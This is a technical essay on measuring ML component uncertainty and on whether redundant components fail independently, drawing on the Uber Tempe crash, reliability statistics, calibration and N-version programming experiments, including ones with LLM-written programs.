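On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed what the car's software did.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h). At that speed, a car with good brakes on a dry road can stop in about 31 metres. The car had detected her in time to stop, but the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

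The changing labels were harmful because the software used them to predict movement. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow its lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the label changed, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict the path. Herzberg was moving steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding the positions that would have shown this. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited a second before responding, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

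Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and the investigators named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

Whether the object was a vehicle or a bicycle hardly mattered for the decision to brake. As in Gansch and Adee's example, a system that stops for both doesn't need to tell them apart. The uncertainty affected braking because a design rule made position depend on classification. If the software had kept the tracking history, the same changes in classification would probably have done far less harm. A test of the classifier alone could have measured how often its answer changed, but not how each change affected the path prediction. The designers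 could also have treated repeated changes as a reason to slow down, much as the drone researchers' monitor treats an erratic heading as a warning.

### Uncertainties that interact

Systems built on language models have more of these connections, because several models may exchange text, share a memory and operate other software. In *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems*, Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that invents an intermediate result and stores it in shared memory. A second model retrieves the result and uses it as a setting for a software tool. Testing either model alone would not reveal the problem.

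Vaidhyanathan and colleagues sort interactions between uncertainties into four types. Two uncertainties may be independent, or one may dominate the other, so that reducing the lesser one achieves little. They may also amplify each other (augmentation), or conflict, with contradictory effects on the system.

A Bayesian network can represent such interactions if someone can fill in its probability tables. In MUDD's figures for separate networks, segmentation is uncertain 11 per cent of the time when only aleatory uncertainty is high and 42 per cent of the time when only epistemic uncertainty is high. If the two acted independently, segmentation would be uncertain 48 per cent of the time when both were high. The figure in the table is 100 per cent, which indicates augmentation, although it may partly reflect how the threshold was set.

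Vaidhyanathan and colleagues assign the types by argument, without measurements. For a system that manages cloud computing, for instance, they argue that outdated memory matters more than the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, because extra room doesn't help if the memory is unreliable. But a model also can't use up-to-date memory that doesn't fit within the limit. Engineers would have to test which of the two matters more in a given system.

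More practically, they point out that countermeasures also interact. In the same example, engineers can give a model extra documentation to fill gaps in its memory, and can summarise long histories so that they fit. If they do both, the summary may drop the documentation they just added. This contradicts one of the paper's own formulas, under which a combination of measures keeps at least all the benefits of each.

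*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) looks at a system in which several language models help doctors interpret heart ultrasound scans. It proposes recording each uncertainty along with those it came from and those it affects, so that a doctor can trace a doubtful diagnosis back to, say, a missing blood-flow measurement. The record also includes decisions made despite remaining uncertainty, so it would show when someone accepted uncertainty, which Serban and Visser's survey of architects could not. The paper reports that this approach improved reliability, but it illustrates this with examples and gives no failure rates.

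In one of those examples, neither model is wrong by its own standard. A general triage model classifies a heart rate of 140 beats a minute as an emergency, while a paediatric model classifies it as normal for a newborn. The danger arises when one model passes its conclusion to the other without the patient's age.

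## Can the uncertainty be measured well enough to decide?

Engineers who know how a component's errors affect the system still need to know how often those errors occur. They can measure the average error rate before release, or have the system estimate the chance of an error for each output during operation. The estimate of the average can be good even when the estimates for single outputs are poor.

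### How many trials a low error rate takes

The formula behind an uncertainty wrapper's bound for a group without errors also works for a whole component. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below p, developers need n trials without an error, where, for small p,

n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p.

Demonstrating an error rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials. Pai's runway-sign calculation needed only about 26,000 images because it was for a miss rate of 10 per cent.

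A test that allows no errors is also hard to pass. A component with a true error rate of 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 300,000 trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time. Developers can allow a few errors if they run more trials.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | Chance that a component twice as good as required passes |
|---|---|---|
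| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 5 | 1,050,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,700,000 | 77% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent and represent real operation. A camera that takes ten images a second records 300,000 of them in just over eight hours, but most would be nearly identical to the previous image. If a car met one new pedestrian a minute, 300,000 separate encounters would take 5,000 hours. If the developers retrain the component after an error, they have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different component.

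Someone also has to know the right answer in every trial. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, 300,000 trials produce about 300 apparent errors that people have to check by hand. If the labeller and the component make the same mistake, it goes unnoticed.

### Weighting the results by expected use

The average also depends on the mix of test cases. The detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog misses about 2 per cent overall when one pedestrian in twenty appears in fog. If half of the test images are foggy, it misses 10.5 per cent, and in a winter when one pedestrian in five appears in fog, it misses 4.8 per cent. Developers can correct for this by weighting the error rate λᵢ in each condition by the share of use Opᵢ that falls under it:

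λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) applies this formula on a much finer scale. Dong, Huang and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells so small that a single answer should be right throughout each one. They then estimate how often real use produces inputs from each cell, and test random inputs from the cell to find its error rate. In their simplest example, the inputs are points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The unweighted average error rate over all cells is 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by use raises it to 0.49 per cent, because the errors cluster near the middle of the square, where most real inputs fall.

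However, the model got 1.8 per cent of ordinary test points wrong. If the data represent real use, as Dong and colleagues assume, this is a direct estimate of the same quantity, and it is almost four times the method's estimate. One likely reason is that the method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct in cells without data, where nobody has recorded the right answer. If the model is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method counts no errors. The upper bound, at 97.5 per cent confidence, also rounds to 0.49 per cent, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

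Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the pattern of use from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. They acknowledge that the data may not represent real use, because developers normally collect similar amounts for every class.

### Doubt about the evidence itself

A confidence bound takes the test data at face value. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, want developers who judge whether a component meets a requirement to consider how far they trust the evidence as well. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are

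belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, work through an example with a network that recognises German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98 per cent. The formulas give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. The corresponding range for the true rate is 95.6 to 99.1 per cent, so they suggest the lower limit as a cautious figure. They call the range a 95 per cent interval, but its limits are those of a 99 per cent interval.

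They then discount the opinion by t, the belief that the evidence is sound. They multiply both the belief and the disbelief by t and add the amount removed to the uncertainty. Discounting for errors in the network's own confidence scores lowers the cautious figure to 94 per cent. Discounting next for driving conditions missing from the data lowers it to 91 per cent if the data cover 99 per cent of the relevant combinations of conditions, and to 70 per cent if coverage is 90 per cent.

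Suppose the network had to recognise at least 95 per cent of construction signs. By the same formulas, developers could be more than 99 per cent confident from the counts alone that it met this requirement. With both discounts, their confidence would be roughly 90 per cent if the data covered 99 per cent of the combinations, and below 50 per cent if the data covered only 90 per cent.

The discount for missing conditions makes sense because the network might behave differently under those conditions. The discount for confidence scores is harder to justify, since the network missed ten signs regardless of its confidence. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to check how well the resulting ranges match the real statistical uncertainty. Until they do, the method is more useful for finding which doubt matters most than for producing a figure to compare with a safety target.

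Developers can also revise such an opinion after release. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, start with a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, and add uncertainty because they don't know how good the data are. In a simulator, a monitor then records a violation whenever the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones in an image.

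With an ordinary statistical update, one more miss after 2,440 results would lower the estimate by only 0.04 percentage points. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore use a rule that cuts confidence immediately after a violation and rebuilds it gradually. This works as an alarm, but the resulting number no longer estimates the error rate. The monitor also requires the true positions of the cones, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road.

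### What calibration shows

Uncertainty estimates for individual outputs are calibrated if they match the observed error rates. For example, of all outputs with an estimated 10 per cent chance of being wrong, 10 per cent should be wrong.

Suppose the detector from the fog example encounters 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them in fog. It misses 95 in clear weather and 100 in fog, or 1.95 per cent overall. An estimator that gives every output a 2 per cent chance of being wrong is almost perfectly calibrated on average, but its estimate is ten times too low in fog. A system that accepts outputs with an estimate below 5 per cent would accept all of them, including those in fog, which account for more than half of the misses.

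The usual squared-error score barely reflects this. Groß and colleagues divide the score into parts:

score = variance − resolution + unreliability.

The variance depends only on how often the component is wrong. Resolution measures how much the estimates separate risky cases from safe ones, and unreliability measures how far they are from the observed error rates. The estimator that always gives 2 per cent scores 0.0191. One that correctly gives 1 per cent in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog scores 0.0174, only 9 per cent better. Groß and colleagues also report overconfidence separately, as the part of unreliability that comes from estimates that are too low. But overconfidence would also be zero for the constant estimator, because the calculation groups outputs by their estimate and so puts clear and foggy images in the same group.

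Gerber and colleagues call an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level. Such a bound allows for chance in the calibration data, but it still applies to the average of a group. With enough data, a group that mixed clear and foggy images would get a bound close to 2 per cent. Developers therefore have to know which conditions matter for safety and check calibration separately in each one.

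For some purposes, the order of uncertainty estimates matters more than their values. A hospital might have a doctor review the 5 per cent of scans with the highest estimates. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that calibration alone can't fix errors in this ranking. If developers double every estimate, the values may become more accurate, but the doctor still reviews the same scans.

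### Estimates from inside and outside the model

Some uncertainty estimates come from inside the model, for example from its confidence scores. Rabanser compares the answers of versions saved at different points in a single training run, which takes less computation than training several networks. An uncertainty wrapper works from outside the model, using error rates counted on fresh data and observable factors such as rain. It can respond only to the factors on its list, whereas an inside estimate can respond to anything in the image but depends on what the model learned in training.

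*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* cites earlier comparisons of wrappers with estimates made inside the model and with other methods that work outside it, and describes the results as "promising". An average score can hide a tenfold error in fog, so a better average would not show which method is safer.

A guarantee can hide such an error too. Conformal prediction, another outside method, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Its basic form guarantees this only on average over all inputs. If one image in twenty is foggy, the set could contain the right answer 98 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 38 per cent in fog, and still meet the guarantee.

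Inside estimates can also fail when conditions change. In the test by Aldomà and colleagues, five networks trained on animals and vehicles didn't systematically disagree more when given images of house numbers. Whether outside estimates stay correct depends on what has changed. If fog becomes more common, a separate estimate for fog stays correct, but a single estimate of 2 per cent for all weather becomes too low. If the fog becomes denser than in the calibration data, both estimates become too low.

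A model's own uncertainty estimates are also harder to trust if the supplier has an interest in the outcome. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny people a service while its accuracy stays high. The proposed defence combines calibration checks with a cryptographic proof that the supplier is running the model it claims to run.

### A separate estimate for each situation

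CUBICS makes a separate estimate for each situation instead of relying on a single average. Herd and colleagues published it in August 2026. They trained a detector on 70,000 driving images and tested the method on 10,000 others, sorted by weather and time of day. The table shows the results for people. The last column is a standard lower bound calculated from the counts, as if each person were an independent trial.

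| Situation | People in the images | People found | Best estimate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 64% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 54% |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 9% |

CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall estimate. For people, this estimate is 65 per cent, the same as from pooling the data, but with 21 times as much uncertainty. In effect, the method treats the 24,650 observations as if there were only about 1,150, because many situations have little data and how often each one occurs is also uncertain.

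Herd and colleagues first checked the method in a simulation with eight situations, each with a known failure rate. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had moved close to the true rates. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. In the simulation, the current situation was always known, and the failure rates never changed.

On the road, the system may misjudge the situation. To test the effect of this, Herd and colleagues moved part of the clear-day results into other situations and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for foggy dawn. By their formula, moving 1 per cent of the clear-day results would raise the estimate from 25 to 51 per cent and reduce its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030, making it less accurate but more confident. This contradicts their conclusion that the uncertainty increases and that such mistakes therefore don't lead to overconfidence.

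### Distance from the training data

A system can also check whether its current inputs resemble the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes how one such method, SafeML, compares the distribution of values in the two sets. One of the measures it can use, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is

D = max |F_training(x) − F_current(x)|,

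where F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If D exceeds a threshold, the system can disregard the component's output or switch to a planned response.

Fraunhofer IESE tested the idea on traffic signs and on photographs of people. Images with added noise, blur, snow or fog were much further from the training data than ordinary test images were, by every distance measure used. Such measures can therefore detect a change that affects many images, such as fog or a damaged lens. The test didn't compare distances with the component's errors, so it doesn't show how well distance predicts a wrong answer.

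A single strange image is harder to detect. In a batch of 50, one image can change D by at most 0.02, while chance alone pushes D above about 0.19 in one of every twenty ordinary batches. A mattress on the road might be gone before it changed D noticeably.

Distance also can't reveal errors on familiar inputs. The ten construction signs that Herd and Burton's network missed came from the same collection as its training images, so a distance measure probably wouldn't have rejected them. And a network can be right about an unfamiliar image. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images rejected some pedestrians that the detector had correctly found.

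### What both measurements leave out

The average error rate doesn't capture ontological uncertainty when the same people design the component and its tests. If nobody thought of a person lying on the road, the test set probably contains no such case, and 300,000 trials without an error provide no evidence about it. Weighting conditions by use doesn't help, because a condition missing from the list has no weight.

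Randomly chosen trials from real operation are better, because they include surprises as often as they occur in use. If 300,000 such trials produced no errors, the bound of 1 in 100,000 would cover unforeseen causes too. But it would not cover causes that could arise only after the trials, such as a new type of vehicle introduced a year later. The people who label the results would also have to recognise unforeseen failures.

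Estimates for single outputs have the same gap. If the designers overlooked a condition, a wrapper has no factor for it and CUBICS has no situation for it. A distance measure may still flag a new input as unusual if it looks different enough, but the system would have no data from which to estimate the chance of an error.

The Uber car in Tempe might not have had even that warning, because a person, a bicycle and a road at night may each have resembled its training data. Yet the software did not account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

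### Which decisions a rough estimate can support

A rough estimate is enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing. Braking is then the better choice whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 1 per cent. If the estimate is 20 per cent, the car should brake even if the estimate is ten times too high. If the estimate is 0.5 per cent and could be wrong by a factor of five, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. That range includes values above and below 1 per cent, so the estimate is too rough to decide whether to brake.

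Developers can often reject a component on very little evidence. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector in the CUBICS test found 5 of 22 people. The upper bound on its success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is only 42 per cent, which is enough evidence to keep a car that depends on it out of such fog. The detector that Oboril and colleagues tested exceeded its limit by so much that even an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate would not have changed the decision to reject it.

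Developers can also use rough uncertainty estimates to decide where to collect more data, and hospitals can use them to choose which scans a doctor should review first. Rough estimates can justify extra caution during operation, since slowing down for a false alarm usually does little harm.

Good average calibration can't justify less caution. A car that follows more closely because its estimate of the road's grip seems reliable may crash if that estimate is wrong. The vehicle-following simulation used thresholds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and good average calibration doesn't show that an estimate is that accurate on a particular wet road.

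Accepting a component against a strict safety target is just as demanding. To show an error rate below one in a billion, developers would need three billion independent trials without an error, and would have to repeat them after retraining. If two redundant components failed independently, each could have an error rate of about 1 in 32,000 and still meet the target, which would take only about 95,000 error-free trials to show.

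## Do redundant components fail independently?

Multiplying the failure rates of two redundant components is valid only if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Engineers widely assumed this was true of programs written by separate teams that had no contact. An experiment in the 1980s contradicted that assumption for ordinary software, and a smaller body of evidence suggests it doesn't hold for learned components either.

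### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write programs from the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar reflections, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program into the experiment only after it passed 200 random tests.

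Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

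About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot an angle of 180 degrees. This second mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Shared faults also appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

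Most of the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had less than a year of work experience, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. But Knight and Leveson note that their most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. How much failures overlap seems to depend on how people work. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which better training and a stable specification drastically reduced coincident failures. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence didn't hold for this program, and that redundancy may improve reliability less than the theory predicts.

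### Why working separately is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this could happen, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some inputs are harder than others, for everyone. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input x. If two versions come from this population at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

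P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, so versions developed this way can at best match independence on average, and they do so only if every input is equally hard.

The detector from the fog example shows how large the second term can be. It misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather, 20 per cent in fog and 1.95 per cent overall. If two such detectors failed independently, they would both miss the same pedestrian in 0.04 per cent of cases. If their misses were independent only within each kind of weather, they would do so in 0.01 per cent of cases in clear weather and 4 per cent in fog, or 0.21 per cent overall, which is more than five times as often. A majority vote among three such detectors would then reduce misses by a factor of 3.6, compared with 17 if they failed independently.

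Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case that they thought realistic. Every program handles the same 99 per cent of inputs correctly, a tenth of the programs fail on each of the hardest inputs, and a single version fails about twice in 10,000 cases. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen.

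Majority voting can also make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of versions fail on some input, a vote among three fails on it 65 per cent of the time, and adding more versions raises that figure towards 100 per cent. A person in an unusual costume might be such an input for pedestrian detectors.

The formula describes an average over many possible pairs of versions. Two particular versions can have weaknesses that don't overlap at all, so a designer can't infer from the theory how a particular pair will behave.

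### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) generalised the model to versions that come from deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

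Suppose half of all pedestrians appear at night, and a camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 9 per cent at night, or 5 per cent overall. If two such cameras fail independently within day and within night, they would miss the same pedestrian 0.41 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent if they failed independently overall. If a thermal camera replaced one of them, it might miss 9 per cent by day, when the road is warm, and 1 per cent at night. It would also miss 5 per cent overall, but the two sensors would miss the same pedestrian only 0.09 per cent of the time.

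Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument to redundant components in general. The argument applies whenever a component's failure probability varies with its operating conditions, as it does for cameras and neural networks.

The theory shows that methods can have complementary weaknesses, but not which methods do. It is also less helpful for voting systems than for systems that need only one working version. For two-out-of-three systems, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods without assuming conditions that nobody can verify.

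### What a few shared failures cost

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of voting. Suppose that each of three versions fails with probability p, that a fraction β of those failures hits all three at once, and that the rest are independent. The vote then fails with a probability of roughly

βp + 3(1 − β)²p².

| Share of failures common to all three | Wrong votes per 100,000, if each version fails 1% of the time | Improvement over one version |
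|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 34 times |
| 5% | 77 | 13 times |
| 10% | 124 | 8 times |
| 50% | 508 | 2 times |

When the versions share a tenth of their failures, those shared failures cause 100 of the 124 wrong votes. Adding more versions can't remove those 100, so the improvement can never exceed a factor of 10.

Using more reliable versions doesn't solve the problem either. If each version failed only 0.1 per cent of the time, the improvement would be 334 times if failures were independent, but still just under 10 times if a tenth of failures were in common.

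The number of versions that share each failure also matters. If each version shared a tenth of its failures with only one other version at a time, the vote would improve reliability by a factor of about 6 instead of 8, because two wrong versions are enough to outvote the third.

### Object detectors that look at the same scene

Machida brought N-version designs to machine learning in 2019, using several image classifiers or altered versions of the input image to make classification more reliable. Machida measured coverage, the share of images that at least one version classifies correctly, and certainty, the share that all versions classify correctly. Another team proposed counting the errors that only one network makes and those that all networks make.

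These measures are too coarse for a street scene. If an image shows ten people and every detector misses a different one, no detector is entirely right, so the image counts as a complete failure. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, therefore count objects instead. For an image x, O(x) is the set of all objects that are really there or that some version falsely reports, and Eᵢ(x) is the set that version i gets wrong. Then

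coverage = 1 − average of |E₁(x) ∩ E₂(x) ∩ …| / |O(x)|,

certainty = 1 − average of |E₁(x) ∪ E₂(x) ∪ …| / |O(x)|.

Coverage counts an object as safe if any version handles it correctly, while certainty counts it as safe only if all versions do. Any voting rule should give a result between the two.

Nagao and Machida tested this in one town of a driving simulator, with 2,000 images from each of five cameras mounted side by side. They combined up to five detection models on the central camera's images, and separately ran one model on images from up to five cameras.

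| Versions | Coverage, different models | Certainty, different models | Coverage, different cameras | Certainty, different cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% | 85% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| 5 | 96% | 63% | 90% | 69% |

Different models covered more errors than different camera positions, and the second version helped much more than the fifth.

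They then added two more models and tried all 21 pairs and 35 triples. Their figures can be used to check whether the models fail independently, though they don't do this themselves. For a pair, the share of objects that both models get wrong is 1 minus coverage, and the share that at least one gets wrong is 1 minus certainty. These two shares add up to the sum of the models' error rates. If the models failed independently, the share both get wrong would be the product of their error rates. For a given sum, that product is largest when the rates are equal, so it can be at most the square of half the sum.

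| Pair of models | Objects both get wrong | Most that independence would allow |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n and RetinaNet | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% |

All 21 pairs exceeded the limit, by factors of 1.8 to 4.1. The worst pair was two YOLO models, and the best was two models with quite different designs. Different designs therefore help, but no pair failed independently. Nagao and Machida varied the model and the camera position, but not the type of sensor, and an object that is hidden or tiny in the image is hard for every model.

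High coverage is useful only if the system can tell which version is right. The triple with the highest coverage had 95 per cent coverage and 64 per cent certainty, so almost a third of the objects depended on the voting rule. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output by average precision, which accounts for both missed and false detections. The best single model, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. None of the 35 triples beat it under majority voting, and the best of them scored 0.571. When the system accepted anything that at least one model detected, the best triple scored 0.593, slightly higher than RetinaNet.

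Nagao and Machida argue that such scores hide a combination's potential because they depend on the voting rule. That is a good reason to report coverage as well, but a car has to use some voting rule, and only that rule's output protects its passengers.

They also advise designers who are adding a third model to choose one that has low certainty with both existing models. This advice is unreliable because certainty falls whenever a model makes more mistakes, including mistakes that don't improve coverage. In their own results, YOLOv5n has lower certainty with both FCOS and SSD than YOLOv11n does, yet adding YOLOv5n to that pair gives 93.7 per cent coverage, against 94.1 per cent for YOLOv11n. A designer who has the models' outputs can calculate the coverage of each triple directly.

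### Programs written by language models

Language models can easily produce many versions of a program, and researchers used them in 2026 to study shared failures on a much larger scale.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the same specification and 200-test entry requirement, and again ran a million random inputs. Five coding agents, running 23 language models, each wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 met the entry requirement. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 such inputs expected if the programs failed independently.

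Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that can contain three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

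Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, which averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. They regard this as the strongest evidence yet for N-version programming with coding agents. But one very poor program produced more than half of the failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. If failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged only about 0.3 failures.

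*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed the same tests as one another. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, and on extreme inputs 72 per cent did.

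They also measured how much of the expected benefit voting delivers:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the members).

Reliability here is the share of problems for which every test succeeds. It rose from 0.88 with a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. These gains were 43 and 44 per cent of what independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were 27 and 24 per cent. Using different models mattered most, different languages mattered less, and different prompts hardly mattered.

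The best pairing of models reached a reliability of 0.97, but one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. A team with one clearly better version may therefore gain nothing by adding weaker ones. The twelve models tested did not include the largest available, and the stronger ones had less similar failures, so newer models' failures may overlap less.

For a strict safety target, the number of failures that remain matters more than effectiveness, the share of the possible gain that voting delivers. In the calculation with a tenth of failures in common, voting delivers 90 per cent of that gain but leaves four times as many failures as independence would. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, measured on single inputs, voting delivered about two thirds of the gain but left more than 400 times as many failures as independence would.

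### People and models as complements

Almeida and colleagues found the clearest sign of the complementary weaknesses that Littlewood and Miller predicted. They compared programs from 14 language models with thousands that people had written before such models were common, using three small tasks from a programming website. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed, which is more generous than voting because it assumes that the system can always recognise the right answer.

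On one task, each of 3,725 inputs caused about 43 per cent of the human programs to fail, but only 2.5 per cent of the programs from commercial models. Pairing a human program with a model's program usually did better than pairing two of the same kind. In some groups, the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

In most cases the pairs fell far short of independence. On a second task, with programs that fail on average once in 100,000 cases, independent failures would have made a pair 100,000 times as reliable as a single program. A pair of one human-written and one model-written program was 407 times as reliable, compared with 212 times for two human-written programs and 119 times for two model-written ones.

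The improvement ratio can mislead when one program is much more reliable than the other. Almeida and colleagues found a 2.9-million-fold improvement when they paired human programs with those from weaker models, but warn that nearly all the reliability came from the human program. Suppose one program fails in 40 per cent of cases and the other in one case in 100,000, independently. Both then fail together in one case in 250,000. That failure rate is 50,000 times lower than the average of the two programs' rates, but only 2.5 times lower than the better program's rate.

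### What the coding results mean for perception

The programming experiments confirm that independently written versions still fail together when some inputs are hard for all of them. A seemingly large change, such as using a different programming language, may leave the same inputs hard. Eckhardt and Lee's argument doesn't depend on the type of component, and Nagao and Machida's detectors show the same pattern.

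The numbers from the programming tasks don't apply to detectors. Each task had an exact specification and a reference program or worked answers for checking outputs. The shared mistakes were mostly errors of reasoning, such as choosing the wrong circle, which someone can correct after finding them. Detectors may also share faults that are harder to correct, such as gaps in their training data. But designers can add a different type of sensor to a perception system, while two programs always receive the same input.

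Knight and Leveson also drew each test input at random, whereas successive camera images are correlated, so two detectors might both miss the same person for a full second.

The coding results apply more directly to the conventional software around a network, such as the code that prepares images or combines votes. If two language models each write a version of that code, the two versions may not fail independently.

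### What to measure before relying on redundancy

A designer should run the components on the same cases and count how often they fail together in a dangerous way. For the SMIRK emergency brake, the designer should count shared misses and shared false detections separately, and treat each approach to a pedestrian as one case.

Suppose two detectors face 100,000 pedestrians and each misses 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian about 10 times. If this happens 100 times, the designer should assume the pair has a miss rate of one in 1,000, or slightly higher to allow for chance, not one in 10,000. The designer should also repeat the count in fog, at night and in other difficult conditions.

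The combined output under the actual voting rule then has to beat the best single component. Beating the average component isn't enough, as the GPT-OSS and RetinaNet results show.

Testing whether redundant programs fail together requires correct answers established separately from the programs' output. Knight and Leveson describe proposals to test two programs by treating their output as correct whenever they agree, which would hide the failures that defeat redundancy, where both programs give the same wrong answer. When tests do find shared failures, their causes are worth tracing. Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 faulty programs for one problem and found 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying cause.

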